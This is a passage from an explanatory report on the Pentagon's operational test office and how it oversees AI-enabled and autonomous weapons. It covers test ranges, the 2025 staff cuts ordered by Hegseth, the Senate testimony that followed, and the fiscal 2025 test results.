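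Henninger described early operational evaluation and better use of data as "short-term patches" on an outdated approach to risk. The larger plan was for the office to work in a new way that would speed up military advantage "beyond merely validating programs". This could bring useful advice to developers sooner, but it could also make the office partly responsible for the speed of programs that it must be free to delay.

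### An autonomous program that left the oversight list

The Army's Air Launched Effects are drones that an aircraft releases in flight to find enemy air defences, act as decoys, disrupt communications or attack. The Army wants a group of these drones to redistribute its tasks without direct orders from an operator when it loses or gains a member. To test this, the Army could remove drones mid-mission, jam the group's radio links, and check whether the remaining drones still follow the commander's intent.

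The office put the program on its oversight list in February 2023. The Army scheduled an operational demonstration for the summer of 2024 but cancelled it because the technology was immature. In July 2025 the program moved to a faster acquisition process for urgent needs, which allows the Army to issue, revise and reissue the drones as the technology improves. The office reported that it then removed the program from its list because of this change. The entry contains no test results for the drones' autonomy.

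Continuous testing is meant to handle repeated releases. The Department of Defense manual still applies because it covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems on every acquisition path, but the Army no longer needs the office's approval to depart from it.

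## Test ranges, staff and the 2025 cuts

Testing a system throughout its life requires ranges where troops can use it in realistic conditions and staff who can interpret the results. The office has said since at least 2020 that the Pentagon is short of both. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut more than half of its own staff.

### Old ranges and new systems

In DOT&E's report for fiscal 2020, Behler wrote that most test ranges dated from around the Second World War, and that the Pentagon had updated most of them in the 1980s but done little since. He called this an "admittedly unscientific observation" from three years of visiting test sites. Aircraft at Eglin Air Force Base still flew over the terrain where the Doolittle Raiders trained for their 1942 raid on Japan. Raymond O'Toole, then acting director, made the same point at a 2021 National Academies workshop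 and named AI and autonomous systems among the technologies the ranges had to adapt to.

Behler had also asked the National Academies to study whether the ranges would be adequate from 2025 to 2035. The part on AI, autonomous systems and other advanced weapons was to be classified, so the public cannot use it to check the office's complaint.

Old test ranges still provide real weather and the real terrain that a vision model needs, so age is not their main problem. To test a group of autonomous drones, testers also need radio frequencies for the drones' links, instruments that record where each drone went, enemy stand-ins that react, and an area where a drone that turns unexpectedly will not hit anyone. Safety measures can conflict with the purpose of the test, because testers learn little about what a drone would do alone if safety staff keep it in a narrow corridor or an operator takes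 over whenever it strays. In its March 2026 report, DOT&E listed safety restrictions and unrealistic conditions caused by range or instrument limits among the problems it found in the year's tests.

Range time is also scarce. Showing that a model fails at most 1 percent of the time takes about 300 runs without a failure. At an assumed four runs a day, that would take about 75 days for one version of the model in one set of conditions.

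The March 2026 report asks for several things that would help:

- stand-ins for unmanned systems that are always available and regularly updated
- safe areas where several unmanned systems can operate together, with radio spectrum and instruments to record their effect on a mission
- live data from autonomous systems for the software that works out simulated weapon hits during open-air trials
- a credible "synthetic range", or simulated test range, for autonomous systems

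The synthetic range would support two kinds of testing. In software-in-the-loop testing, engineers run a drone's software in a simulated world on ordinary computers, which lets them run many trials at once. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, they connect the drone's actual processor to the simulation. The second method is slower, but it can reveal errors that appear when developers compress a model to fit that processor.

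A synthetic range also needs realistic models of enemy weapons. DOT&E concedes that rival powers are developing weapons faster than the Pentagon can produce validated models of them. Recent shipboard electronic warfare programs had only two threat models that the intelligence agencies had validated. With so few, a synthetic range could run thousands of trials and still leave out an important threat.

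The office did not say how much its requests for unmanned and autonomous systems would cost. In the same report, it noted that the Missile Defense Agency received $530 million in fiscal 2025 towards replacing two ships that support missile tests. The agency expects the new ships to be fully operational in fiscal 2030 and 2031. If ranges for autonomous systems take as long, developers will have replaced today's models several times before testers can use the ranges.

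Henninger told the Senate Armed Services Committee in writing that test infrastructure was not robust enough for realistic tests of joint command and control. Safety and security rules limit jamming on the ranges, and commercial use of the radio spectrum further restricts testing. But at the July 2025 hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked whether the Pentagon was testing unmanned aerial and undersea systems adequately, and Henninger said yes, according to the committee's transcript, *To Consider the Nominations of Mr. Michael T. Powers* (2025). Henninger added that these systems were "not perhaps fully autonomous but semi-autonomous", so the answer offers little reassurance about the more autonomous systems that the new ranges are meant for.

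### Whether to hire experts or borrow them

Behler wrote in DOT&E's fiscal 2020 report that the skills for testing and managing AI-driven systems did "not exist in DoD today". He did not expect the Pentagon to build them internally, because private companies would always offer better pay and more flexible work. He proposed a university-affiliated research centre that would give the Pentagon a network of universities and commercial partners to call on as needed. He compared it to a university consortium for hypersonics the Pentagon had launched that October.

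By 2023, the claim that the skills did not exist was too strong. The office had a chief learning and AI officer, and its staff could review research on testing AI and draft a manual. The harder problem was having enough people with these skills for all the programs that needed them.

Outside experts can develop a better way to detect drift, but someone in the office still has to decide whether a particular test plan is good enough and defend that decision to a program manager. Henninger promised the Senate Armed Services Committee that a civilian on the office's staff would review and approve all work by federally funded research centres. This protects the office's independence, but it also limits how much outside help a small civilian staff can use.

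In March 2026 DOT&E again called for investment in recruiting, training and keeping specialists in AI, data analysis and software engineering. It said testers need expertise in software integration and data analytics to gather and analyze enough data to measure the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems. These needs apply to the whole testing workforce, most of which belongs to the armed services.

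### What Hegseth ordered

In a memo of 27 May 2025, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), Hegseth told the office to drop all "non-statutory or redundant functions" immediately. He limited its staff to 30 civilians, including at most one senior executive, and 15 military personnel. Civilians who lost their posts were to receive notice within seven days, and all the office's senior executives went on leave. Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, took over as acting head.

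The memo also ended all contractor support within seven days. The office could ask for some of it back after 60 days, subject to review by the deputy secretary. Hegseth expected the changes to save more than $300 million a year.

News reports differ on how many people worked in the office before the 2025 cuts. A defense official put the total at 94 (82 civilians and 12 military personnel), according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to restructure weapons testing office, cut personnel*. CBS News reported 118 civilians and cited budget documents for an annual cost of roughly $377 million.

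| Measure | Before | After | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff, from the official's count | 94 | 45 | 52% |
| Civilians, from the official's count | 82 | 30 | 63% |
| Civilians, from the CBS News count | 118 | 30 | 75% |
| Annual budget, if the savings are as stated | $377 million | $77 million | 80% |

Senator Elizabeth Warren said at the hearing that Hegseth had cut the staff by 74 percent and the budget by 80 percent. The staff figure probably comes from the higher count of civilians and leaves out military personnel, whose number was due to rise from 12 to 15. The budget figure matches the memo's estimate of savings.

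Salaries can account for only a small part of the $300 million in savings. Even if the office lost 88 civilians who each cost $250,000 a year, it would save $22 million. Most of the savings would have to come from contracts and other activities.

The contracts matter for AI because they paid for specialists, including analysts from the Institute for Defense Analyses, who attended tests alongside the office's staff. Behler had described the institute as the office's main federally funded research centre. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, says in *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* that contractors had historically filled gaps in the staff's expertise. Behler had wanted to borrow more outside talent, and the order stopped the main existing way of doing so, at least for two months.

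### Duplication and speed against independent checks

Hegseth based the order on an internal review. According to the memo, the review found functions that slowed the delivery of the best systems to troops. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell told reporters that the change would remove redundancy and give the armed services and combatant commands "greater trust", DefenseScoop reported. Senator Roger Wicker, the committee's chairman, said at the hearing that the office had become an "excessive bureaucratic obstacle" and that Hegseth had returned it to its original purpose.

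The argument about duplication has some merit, because the services' own test agencies run the trials and a smaller DOT&E does not directly cancel any of them. The office itself says it wants to eliminate duplicate work. But the memo identifies no redundant functions and gives no estimate of how long the office's reviews delay programs. A department directive assigns the office six joint activities, including one that develops tools to reduce aircraft losses in combat. The March 2026 report still lists all six, although they look like natural candidates for removal.

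The cuts could also slow programs, since fewer reviewers may take longer to approve test plans. A former senior defense official, speaking anonymously to DefenseScoop, warned of such delays and of shortcuts by the services. The official also questioned how the cuts would affect the Pentagon's ability to test and field AI and autonomous systems. The memo, the official noted, did not explain who had conducted the review or why the office should keep exactly 30 civilians.

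Critics have suggested another motive for the order. According to Breaking Defense's *Lawmakers press Pentagon on cuts to oversight of key missile defense programs* (2025), Defense News reported days after the order that it stemmed mainly from concern about the office's plans to oversee Golden Dome, the planned missile defence system. The memo does not mention Golden Dome.

Senator Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, said at the hearing that Hegseth had given "no compelling reasons" and that the office might no longer be able to oversee critical programs adequately. Warren cited the V-22 aircraft, saying that the Pentagon had ignored the office's safety warnings and that two of her constituents had died. The V-22 case shows the value of an independent office but is weak evidence about staffing, because the office found the problem and others failed to act on it.

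### How Henninger answered the senators

Senator Angus King asked Henninger how she would do the job with 30 percent of the previous staff while new technologies were making testing harder. Henninger replied that she had not been briefed on the details. She said the Pentagon had 60 days to reconsider the office's resources, but she did not know the status of that process. Counting from the date of the memo, the 60 days had ended five days before the hearing.

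Henninger also pointed out that the services' test agencies carry out the cyber tests, while DOT&E oversees and analyzes them. That description is fair, but overseeing AI tests also takes specialists. When a service tester runs a model on hidden data, someone at DOT&E must still judge whether the data are realistic and whether the developer could have seen them.

Her long-term answer was automation. The office still needs the staff until the automated tools exist, and someone has to build those tools and check that they work.

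Warren asked whether Henninger would tell the public if the office lacked the resources to judge a system's safety. Henninger promised that the office's reports would "always reflect any limitations" and that she would tell the committee the truth. She said she would consider all suggestions for the oversight list and then analyze what belonged there, but she did not promise to add every program Congress asked for.

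### What has happened since

The oversight list shrank from 266 systems in September 2023 to 173 at the end of September 2025, a fall of 35 percent. DOT&E says its review merged some entries and kept others on the list for live fire testing only, so the fall overstates the number of programs that lost all oversight. Even with the shorter list, each of the 45 staff the memo allowed would cover about 3.8 systems, up from about 2.8, without counting the lost contractors.

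In October 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross said that $74.5 billion in public money was at risk of going without oversight. They said the Pentagon appeared to have given Congress inaccurate information about the oversight list, and that there was no evidence it had assessed the risks of the cuts (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Sen. Warren, Rep. Norcross Press Pentagon on Refusal to Provide Justification*, 2025).

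The Senate committee had already asked GAO to review the reorganization. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) covers changes in the office's personnel and structure. GAO briefed congressional staff on preliminary observations in May 2026 and sent the briefing to the committees on 30 June.

In March 2026, ten months after the order, the office said it planned to study the Pentagon's testing workforce to understand "the impact of recent T&E workforce reductions" and find gaps in expertise, including in emerging technology.

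### The fiscal 2025 results

DOT&E judges the quality of each test as well as the weapon. Of 26 evaluations in fiscal 2025, it found the testing adequate in 16, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. It described these results as comparable to those of the previous nine years. The reasons for the lower ratings included too little data, invalid simulations, test equipment that differed from what troops would receive, and the limits of test ranges.

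The office published 28 reports evaluating systems that year. In ten, it lacked the data to judge fully whether the system was effective, suitable or survivable. Those ten covered early fielding and early operational tests, which often produce incomplete data whatever the size of the office. The results were mixed where it could reach a judgement.

| Judgement | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2016 to 2024 |
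|---|---|---|
| Effective | 4 of 11 (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Suitable | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

These figures cover all kinds of weapons and do not show how well the Pentagon tests AI. They also rest on very few systems. If the long-run rate of 53 percent still held, chance alone would produce four or fewer effective systems out of 11 about one time in five.

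The figures do not measure the effect of the cuts either. Fiscal 2025 ran from October 2024 to September 2025, so only its last four months came after the order, and testers had planned many of the trials long before. The office also decides for itself whether tests are adequate. If a smaller staff examines tests less closely, it may find fewer faults, and the share of tests rated adequate could hold steady or even rise as oversight weakens. Better measures would be how long the office takes to approve a test plan, how many tests its staff attend, and how many of the people reviewing AI programs have experience with machine learning.

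### What two outside reports recommended

Two outside groups recommended changes to testing shortly before the cuts. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published its *Report on Test and Evaluation* in 2024 after the Pentagon asked it to look for ways to make all testing faster and more efficient. In March 2025, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made recommendations specifically about testing AI and autonomous systems.

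The board pressed for continuous testing, while CNAS (2025) focused more on the start of a program and called for program offices, testers and operators to talk early and throughout. It also called for shared, validated simulation tools, so that each program would not have to build its own. It recommended test safety policies that cover AI-enabled and autonomous systems, which could help with drones that need freedom to make their own decisions on a range. The two approaches are compatible, and the office has asked for much of both.

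CNAS's most distinctive proposal was for the Pentagon to list characteristics that make AI and autonomous systems unusually hard to assure and maintain. Officials could use the list to identify such projects early and give them more resources and oversight, without relying on a single definition of AI or on what vendors and program offices report about themselves.

The office instead chooses programs for its oversight list based on cost, interest from Congress or the Pentagon, and importance to a critical mission. None of these criteria mentions AI or autonomy, although the last is broad enough to include many such systems. A cheap drone with a frequently retrained model could therefore stay off the list while an expensive truck is on it. Adding the think tank's characteristics to the criteria would correct this but give the office more programs to review, including more that need specialists.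 The office now has less than half the staff it had when the think tank made the proposal.
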